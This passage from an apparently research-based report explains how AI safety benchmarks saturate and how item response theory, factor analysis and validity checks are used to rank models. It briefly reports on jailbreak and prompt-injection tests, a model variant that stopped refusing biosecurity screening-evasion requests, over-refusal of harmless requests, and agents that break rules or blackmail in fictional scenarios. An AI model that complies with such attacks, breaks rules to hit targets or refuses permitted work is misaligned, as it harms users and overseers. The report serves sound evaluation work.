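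Despite these problems, hard items are still useful when a developer wants to check whether it has repaired the particular faults they test. For comparing models from different companies, a fairer set would draw on the failures of many models, with no company supplying most of them, and would exclude the models under comparison from the selection. Such a set would still not estimate the ordinary unsafe rate, which requires a random sample of the prompts that the selection left out, where 99 of the first rival's 100 failures lie. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports results on challenging prompts and a forecast from simulated deployment in separate sections.

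### Harder tests without a fixed list

Some tests get harder without relying on a list of old failures. Half the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. A model that had only learned to recognise the training attacker's style would do worse on this half.

OpenAI also uses attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts, so raising $n$ makes the test harder. If each attempt has an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding against one model and a 1% chance against another, the models resist a single attempt 99.8% and 99% of the time, but resist all of 100 attempts only 82% and 37% of the time. The gap is much wider, but the extra information comes from making 100 times as many attempts, and the score now measures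 resistance to a persistent attacker instead of safety with a typical user.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend longer tests, regular updates, confidence intervals and rules set in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will keep separating the leading models, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions but still have a high index at the default setting. Retirement rules matter most where regulation lists particular benchmarks. Akhtar and Reuel warn that officials often can't update these lists as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question is settled.

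### Reasons to keep running a saturated test

A benchmark that can't rank the leading models may still detect a large decline in safety. If a model fails 5 of 500 items and its successor fails 50, the difference is obvious. OpenAI keeps rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods for this reason.

Such declines do occur. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an even clearer case. The biosecurity organisation tested an early variant of the model on a set of requests for help with evading screening, with OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in this setting, but the new variant rarely did. SecureBio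 told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

Every variant SecureBio tested with the full production safeguards refused the task throughout. An evaluator who tested only the complete system would have seen a perfect score before and after the fix, with no sign that the model itself had stopped refusing.

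## Which items separate safer from less safe models

When nearly every model passes a test, most of its items don't help tell the models apart. Designers of school and aptitude tests have long dealt with this problem through item response theory (IRT), which uses records of who passed which items to estimate how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates the test-takers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that IRT also underlies two well-known measures of AI capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026, several groups applied IRT to safety benchmarks, hoping to shorten them and to rank models that score close to 100%. There is fairly good evidence that it can shorten the benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the safest models.

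### Difficulty, discrimination and information

The usual version, the two-parameter model (2PL), gives the probability that language model $m$ passes item $j$ as

$$P_{mj} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's position on a latent scale, which researchers infer from its answers. Higher values mean safer behaviour on that benchmark. The difficulty $b_j$ is the position at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around that point.

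An item's information is how much one answer to it helps to pin down $\theta$:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j).$$

An item's information is highest when the model has a 50% chance of passing, and it falls towards zero as passing becomes certain. Suppose a model has $\theta = 2$ and two items both have $a = 1.5$.

| | Item with b = 2 | Item with b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model passes | 50% | 99.75% |
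| Chance that a safer model, at θ = 3, passes | 82% | 99.94% |
| Information at θ = 2 | 0.56 | 0.0056 |

The item at $b = 2$ gives about 100 times as much information about this model's position as the item at $b = -2$. Information adds up across items, so five items at $b = 2$ estimate its position about as precisely as 500 items at $b = -2$.

Higher discrimination makes an item more informative only near its own difficulty. Doubling $a$ to 3 would quadruple the information from the harder item but divide the information from the easier one by about 100.

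Many published items are now too easy for the leading models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of 97 SORRY-Bench prompts, so each failed on at most four. Altered versions of the prompts were harder. Both models received 1,836 of these variants, and automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with a variant after refusing the original, though some of these may be classifier errors.

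### From old results to a short test

Researchers start with a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 (pass) or 0 (fail) in each cell. They then fit the 2PL by finding the values of $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ that best explain the table. The software usually assumes that the models' positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This assumption, called a prior, fixes the scale and pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

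Once the item parameters are fixed, testing a new model only requires estimating its $\theta$. In adaptive testing, a program starts with an estimate of 0 and picks the item that is most informative at that value. It then scores the model's answer, updates the estimate and picks the next item. If the first item has $b = 0$ and $a = 1.5$, a pass moves the estimate to about 0.49 and a failure moves it to about −0.49, so the next item will be a little harder after a pass and a little easier after a failure. The program stops after a set number of items, and each model gets its own list.

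A fixed short test gives every model the same items. The simplest way to choose them is to take the items with the most total information across the calibration models, which are the models whose results were used in the fit. A better method adds one item at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the models' combined standard errors. This avoids choosing too many items that measure the same part of the scale.

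Neither kind of short test directly gives a model's unsafe rate on the full benchmark. Adaptive testing selects items that the model has an even chance of failing, so a model with a full-benchmark unsafe rate of 1% might fail four out of ten adaptive items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate the full score with a regression fitted to the calibration models.

### How few items are enough

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the item parameters to the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on a short test with their ranking by full score. The table shows the shortest test length at which adaptive selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90.

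| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 (0.90 not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

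Most of the saving from using six items instead of 5,694 doesn't depend on IRT. With 38 AIR-Bench items, random selection reached 0.93 and adaptive selection 0.94. The full benchmark is much longer than necessary to rank a varied group of models. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as any IRT method, and on SafetyBench it did much better. SafetyBench had results for only 29 models, which left 19 for calibrating more than 11,000 items, so the discrimination estimates probably contained a lot of noise.

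Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models, running 192 on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They removed 188 items that were unanswered or had the same result for every model, then calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items recovered the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The rank correlations with the full benchmarks were 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 items, and by 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

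They also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each of three broad tendencies they found across the benchmarks. The test for how strictly a model refuses had a typical error of 0.047 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.062 for randomly chosen items. That error of 4.7 percentage points is more than twice the gap between models A and B.

Rank correlation can be high despite such an error because the models in these studies differ widely in safety. It also falls only slightly when a test misorders just the few safest models. If a short test reversed the order of the three safest models out of ten and ranked the others correctly, the correlation would still be 0.95. These results are good evidence that a short test can tell a safe model from a clearly less safe one, for example to catch a problem during training, but poor evidence that it can rank the leading models correctly.

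### How stable the item parameters are

Exam boards calibrate items on thousands of people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise. It proposes using the probability a model assigns to the correct option, which gives more information than a pass or fail. This can work for multiple-choice tests, but many commercial providers don't release these probabilities, and written refusals have no fixed list of options to assign them to.

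Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by dividing their models into two halves, fitting the 2PL to each, and taking the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so much of their high discrimination in the first half was due to chance. The extreme case is an item that divides the models perfectly, with every model above some point passing and every model below it failing. A steeper curve always fits such an item better, so the estimate of its discrimination, $a$, grows without limit. Perfect splits arise easily when only two or three models fail an item.

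Adding priors that pull extreme item parameters towards typical values (regularisation) raised the retained share to 68% and 76%. This is a real improvement, but the measure favours strong priors. A prior that forced every item to have the same discrimination would score 100% while removing all information about which items separate models best.

It isn't settled whether items need separate discriminations. A simpler version of IRT, the one-parameter or Rasch model (1PL), gives every item the same $a$. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) favoured the 2PL on all eight benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the 1PL on seven. The researchers chose the 2PL partly because the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, although estimation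 error alone would produce some of that spread.

Stewart and colleagues got a worse result for the 2PL on HarmBench. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the 1PL and 2PL to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They measured error by log-loss, which is 0.69 for always guessing 50% and lower for better predictions. The log-loss was 0.330 for the 1PL and 0.470 for the 2PL. The AIC they report implies that the 2PL also had a log-loss of about 0.47 on the answers used to fit it. The 2PL includes the 1PL as a special case, so a well-fitted 2PL should have done at least as well as the 1PL on those answers. The fitting procedure therefore probably failed to find good parameter values.

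This matters for Spagliardi and colleagues' results because they used the same software package, though with different settings. They checked their fitted curves against each item's overall pass rate and found a close match. A list of the pass rates would match perfectly, so predicting hidden answers is the stronger test.

Even well-estimated parameters may not transfer to new settings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports 159 IRT fits to translated versions of the same benchmarks. Difficulty was the most consistent parameter across languages, and discrimination was the least consistent. A short test made of the items that discriminate best in English may therefore work poorly in another language.

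*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) offers a partial remedy by accounting for uncertainty in the item parameters when choosing items. For tests of 100 items or more, this recovered the full ranking better than treating the estimates as exact in eight of ten comparisons. But neither method reliably beat random selection.

### Whether latent estimates restore resolution at the ceiling

On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95, but Spagliardi and colleagues' estimates of $\theta$ for these models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They conclude that IRT still separates models with similar raw scores, and give the example of two models that scored 0.957 and 0.999 but whose $\theta$ estimates differ by nearly five units.

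On 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and 1 failure. The gap is about 6.5 standard errors by the usual formula for a difference between two proportions, so the raw scores already separate the two models. The scores look alike only because people read percentages near 100 as nearly equal.

The latent scale spreads out the top scores by construction. Near the ceiling, each tenfold cut in the unsafe rate adds about $2.3/a$ to $\theta$, whether from 1% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.01%. This can be useful for displaying small rates, but it doesn't make the measurements more precise.

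The formula for the estimate shows where any extra resolution would have to come from. With the standard prior, it is the value that satisfies

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j a_j\big(x_j - P_j(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If every item has the same discrimination, the estimate depends only on how many items the model passed. The ranking is then exactly the ranking by raw score.

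The prior also affects the size of the gaps near the top. This table shows the estimates for a benchmark of 1,000 identical items with $a = 1.5$ and $b = -2$.

| Failures in 1,000 | θ with the standard prior | θ with a prior twice as wide | θ with no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 3.1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The choice of prior hardly matters for a model with 43 failures. But the same answers can give a gap of 0.3, 0.7 or infinity between a model with no failures and a model with one, depending on the prior. With the standard prior, the gap is less than half its standard error, which is roughly consistent with the raw counts, since a single failure in 1,000 is no evidence of a difference.

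When items differ in discrimination, IRT weights each failure by the item's discrimination, $a$, so two models with five failures each get different estimates if one of them failed more discriminating items. This would be useful if the discriminations were well known. But on the benchmarks that Stewart and colleagues set aside as saturated, a typical item had only about five or six failures among 81 models from which to estimate $a$. Most of those failures probably came from the less safe models, so the weights used to rank the safest models depend largely on how the less safe ones behaved.

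Scorer errors have a large effect here too. Spagliardi and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if the judge models put it in the highest safety category, so an answer rated even slightly doubtful counted as a failure. A scorer with a specificity of 99.5%, much better than the 97% in the earlier example, would wrongly flag about five safe answers in 1,000. In the table's benchmark, that would lower the $\theta$ estimate for a model with one real failure from 2.0 to 1.3. The usual standard error for $\theta$ accounts for neither these errors nor the uncertainty in the item parameters.

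Better item selection can't add information that the items don't provide. If the hardest item on a benchmark has $b = 2$ and $a = 1.5$, it provides only 0.0056 units of information about a model at $\theta = 6$, the same as the easy item in the first example. Separating the safest models requires harder items or many more answers.

### Calibrating on weaker models

Item parameters describe how a particular group of models behaved, as Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge. Benchmark users mostly want to test newer models, which may be safer than any in that group. The two studies above don't test this situation because they split models at random, so the calibration models are as strong as the test models.

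Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026) did test it on seven capability benchmarks. They used the results of 30 models to choose a tenth of the items and then predicted other models' full scores. In the harder version, they used results only from models in the weaker half and predicted scores only for the top 30%. The table gives the typical prediction errors in percentage points.

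| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Their own selection method | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| IRT-based selection | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random items with a statistical correction | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The methods that had learned most from the calibration models did worst on the stronger models. IRT did better than most but still worse than a plain average over random items. The correction in the last row combines random items with predictions based on older models' results, much like the prediction-powered inference described earlier for judge models.

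The error of the IRT-based method rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 points for models from an unfamiliar family, provided the calibration group included models of similar strength. A safety evaluator could therefore reuse a short test for another company's comparable models, but should recalibrate it when a clearly safer generation of models is released. Including some random items each time would show whether the old parameters are still accurate.

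### What odd response patterns reveal

If stronger models fail a benchmark item more often than weaker ones, the item's label may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026) used this idea in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to search for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items are factual multiple-choice questions. In others, the model must choose the best of several answers to a request, and a label marks the supposedly correct choice.

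Land and Bikel used a four-parameter version of IRT:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

The floor $c$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the label by luck. The ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. The study first estimated the positions of 114 models, then fitted each item twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. In the second fit, agreement with the label falls towards zero as models get stronger. The study flagged an item if this second curve explained the answers better.

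This flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to assess each label based on other models' arguments for and against it. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% of those with a single best answer were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models whose disagreement raised the flags, but Land and Bikel also reviewed the items with strong signals by hand.

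In one safety item, a user asks "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" The answer marked as better refuses and lectures about sportsmanship. The other answer mistakes the question for one about domestic violence but at least suggests learning to play better. A model that prefers the second answer fails this item.

Much of the benefit does not require IRT. When labels were ranked by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with them, 91.5% of the top 200 were wrong. Either way, accuracy depends on the number of models. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flagged labels were wrong, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

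A flag justifies reading an item but not automatically changing its label. The method flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions whose labels Land and Bikel treated as correct. On those six, the stronger models seemed to have chosen the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same response pattern as a bad label.

On harmful-request benchmarks, the method could also miss harmless questions included by mistake, like the foxglove question in BeaverTails. A high $\theta$ on these benchmarks may partly reflect a general readiness to refuse. The strictest models will refuse a harmless question and pass, so the item's curve rises as a valid item's would and the method has no reason to flag it. Adding models' over-refusal results to the audit might expose such items.

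Odd patterns in results can also point to a problem with a model. One reward model, which scores answers for use in training, agreed with the flagged labels on 78% of the preference items, while similar models agreed on 38%. It may have learned the benchmarks' labels, including the mistakes, but Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for improbable patterns within a single model's results to detect changed behaviour during a test.

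### Items that matter but don't rank

An item that every model fails gives no information for ranking, so researchers drop it before fitting. But a jailbreak that works on every model may be the most urgent finding in the benchmark. The 188 items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed could include some of these, along with items that every model passed. Researchers should read the universally failed items before discarding them, because the items could also be mistakes. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every model except the reward models disagreed with the label. They read these items and found that 22 had wrong labels and the other 5 had no clear best answer.

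Items that every model passes can also matter, because a later model may fail them. If all earlier models had refused the screening-evasion requests that exposed the faulty GPT-6.2 Astra variant, those requests would have been useless for ranking those models, and a short test built from the earlier results would have left them out.

The 2PL also gives little weight to failures that occur mainly in the models at the top of the scale. For example, only the most capable models might be able to decode a request written in a cipher. If those models are otherwise the safest, the chance of passing falls as $\theta$ rises. The fits described here allow only positive discriminations, so the item's $a$ ends up near zero, and failing it barely lowers a model's estimate. The failure may still be real, and more dangerous than failures that lower the estimate more.

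Some items separate models well for reasons that have little to do with safety. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. WMDP counts a correct answer about dangerous biology as unsafe, so a model can rank as safer because it knows less.

Developers' policies can have a similar effect. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall estimates, and found that the two groups still differed on 13 HarmBench items. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests, the groups differed on only one item. Most of the differences may therefore have come from combining different behaviours in one estimate, although the groups were small, so real differences between the developers remain possible.

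Information also does not reflect severity. If two items have the same discrimination, one that half of comparable models fail is about 25 times as informative as one that 1% of them fail. A program that selects items by information would therefore choose a disputed request for legal advice that many models fail over a request for help with a chemical weapon that few fail. That is the right choice for ranking models, but not for deciding whether to release one. An evaluator can use the short test for ranking and also run all of the most severe items, whatever their information.

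## Whether different benchmarks measure the same kind of safety

A developer who compares two models on one safety benchmark usually wants to know which model is safer in general. The scores support a conclusion about that only if most other safety benchmarks would rank the two models in the same order.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two conditions for claiming that a test measures a particular property. Tests of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates convergent validity with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

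Agreement between benchmarks does not by itself show that they measure the same kind of safety. If tests of fraud, privacy and self-harm ranked models identically, the rankings might reflect a general readiness to refuse, or a quirk of a shared scorer.

Benchmark builders rarely check either condition. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, most of them tests of capability. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its intended property, and 35% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar. These figures are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52) on the 46 papers that two of them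 reviewed.

### Three tendencies in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for shared tendencies in the results of 134 models on eight benchmarks. From their IRT fits they had one estimated position per model per benchmark. They then used factor analysis, which tries to explain a table of this kind with a few hidden quantities, called factors. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{mk} \approx \lambda_{k1} f_{m1} + \lambda_{k2} f_{m2} + \dots,$$

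where $\theta_{mk}$ is model $m$'s position on benchmark $k$, $f_{m1}$ is the model's value on the first factor, and the loading $\lambda_{k1}$ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that factor. If all eight benchmarks measured one kind of safety, a single factor would explain most of the variation. It explained 47%. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Name given to the factor | Benchmarks | Correlations |
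|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench 0.89; each with OR-Bench-Hard −0.67 to −0.77 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models almost alike, even though they use different prompts and different rules for what counts as a failure. Truthfulness, however, is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), so a model's HarmBench score is almost useless for predicting whether it repeats popular misconceptions.

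The number of factors is less certain. Some of the usual criteria support three, while others, including fit to the individual items, support two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider it a robust finding only that there are at least two. The truthfulness and contextual-harm factors also rest on two benchmarks each, so adding one more could change them considerably.

### Why harmful requests need matching benign ones

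OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, so its negative correlation with HarmBench means that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Some of the apparent safety on HarmBench is therefore a general tendency to refuse requests.

A calculation shows how a model can appear safe merely because it is strict. Suppose a model assigns each request a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for benign requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape with a higher mean. The distance between the two means measures how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

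| | Distance between the means | Refusal threshold | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 3 | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Model J | 3 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Model K | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Model J is model H with a lower threshold for refusing. It is no better than H at recognising danger, but its unsafe rate is one seventh of H's. On harmful requests alone, J is indistinguishable from model K, which is better at recognising danger.

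Benign items separate J from K. An evaluator who has both refusal rates can also recover the distance between the means,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate on harmful items}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{refusal rate on benign items}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. This gives 3 for H and J and 4 for K.

The benign items have to resemble the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. If the harmful items are about drugs and the benign ones about cooking, a model that refuses every question about drugs passes both halves. The benign items also have to be hard enough. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) dropped the over-refusal part of WildGuard's test because the models' scores had saturated.

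A correlation across models doesn't mean that every model must trade one error for the other. Model K handles harmful requests better than Model H without refusing more benign ones. The low rates of both errors that Anthropic reports for five recent Claude models suggest that developers can achieve something similar.

A related problem affects tests in which the model acts as a judge. R-Judge asks models to label stored records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and its headline measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records found). If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

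$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the program only 0.5.

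### Whether the factor names are right

The name "contextual harm" fits AdvBench poorly. Its items are blunt commands with little context, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves list it as a test of harm refusal, along with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. Do-Not-Answer, however, was grouped with TruthfulQA.

AdvBench and Health-ORSC may also agree partly because their word-matching scorers both pick up how a model words its refusals. None of the other six benchmarks uses word matching. All four in the refusal-strictness group use language models as judges, and the truthfulness pair uses a trained classifier and a program that measures similarity to reference answers.

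This is inferred from the list of scorers, and the evidence for it is modest. If the groups of four, two and two had formed without regard to scorers, the two word-matching benchmarks would still have been paired 1 time in 14. Rescoring all eight sets of stored answers with one judge model would test the inference directly. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal-strictness group, its earlier position was due to the scorer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise patterns in the loadings and are "not necessarily validated constructs".

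### Fifty-six benchmarks and the effect of format

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured. They removed four benchmarks for saturation and four because scores depended too much on the format of the answer. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but benchmarks of the same kind of safety often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

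They checked this item by item, by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them in two ways. One gave each model a single position for a pair of benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate position on each. When both benchmarks in a pair covered the same concept, separate positions improved the predictions more for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. The improvement was largest when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. But a single position can't represent two tests that run in opposite directions, so this result is still compatible with the finding of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that refusal and over-refusal are opposite ends of one factor.

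Bias scores depended more on a benchmark's design than on its subject. BBQ asks about short social scenes, with separate parts on gender, race and other characteristics. If these parts measured gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score should agree best with other tests of gender bias. Instead, Desai and colleagues found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

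BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

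They also compared how format and concept affect agreement between reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and judge model), sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats into judge model and everything else, the effect of concept disappeared. But every benchmark that used a judge model was a refusal benchmark, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate. The best evidence for an effect of format is SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

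### Agreement by category of harm

Benchmarks can agree overall and still disagree about a particular harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined this for ten categories of harm, using the 13 open models from their crossed design. For each category, they compared how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models with how well that category's ranking agreed with the rankings for other categories in the same benchmark. Campbell and Fiske's conditions require the agreement between benchmarks to be higher.

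| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
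| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass, but none by more than 0.03. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks narrows the interval somewhat, but the margins are still far too small to distinguish the four categories that pass from the three that narrowly fail.

Benchmarks agree well on which models are safer on fraud (good convergence), but the fraud ranking is also nearly the same as the rankings for other harms (poor discrimination). A fraud score may therefore measure little beyond a model's general readiness to refuse. The choice of models probably contributed to the similarity between rankings, because the three that had been altered to stop them refusing would do badly in most categories.

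A benchmark's ranking of models on privacy resembles its own rankings on other harms more than it resembles another benchmark's privacy ranking. The cases on which scorers disagreed most suggest that this happens because scorers define unsafe responses differently. When a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, for example, some scorers count any substantive explanation as unsafe, while others require usable instructions. The prompts may also differ, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories only by name. They describe the analysis as exploratory. A developer who claims that a model protects privacy should therefore say which benchmark supports the claim.

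### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety benchmarks measure how capable a model is. It combined each of 26 chat models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, compared with an average of 0.68 between capability benchmarks. A developer could therefore score higher on such tests by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

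The correlation with capability was between −0.4 and 0.4 for several bias tests. It was −0.67 for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, which means more capable models did worse. A benchmark is distinct from capability only if the correlation is near zero, because a strong negative correlation also ties the score to capability. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of ethical knowledge tend to correlate with capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they advised measuring the correlation each time.

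Later studies also had mixed results. Desai and colleagues found that many benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. OR-Bench's over-refusal test did not fit any of the capability groups they tried.

Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Across about 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the jailbreak correlation rose to 0.34 and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, though both changes could be due to chance. The correlations also depended on the metric used. For the same R-Judge answers, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy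 but at 0.16 with the share of safe records labelled correctly.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over many steps, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. It excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so weak models were not counted as safe for failing harmlessly.

AgentHarm asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, and its score depends on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails looks safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm but also one of the weakest. It labelled 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe. Some of its AgentHarm score could reflect incompetence, and the score would then be a poor guide to the safety of a more capable successor.

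A safety benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still be accurate, because more capable models may really give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions. But such a score adds little to what a buyer already knows from capability tests, and a higher score is weak evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded.

### Four agent benchmarks with unrelated rankings

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared 12 models on four agent benchmarks: AgentHarm; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a performance target. This table shows the unsafe rates of five of the models.

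| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

They summarised the agreement with Kendall's $W$. For $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models without ties, it is

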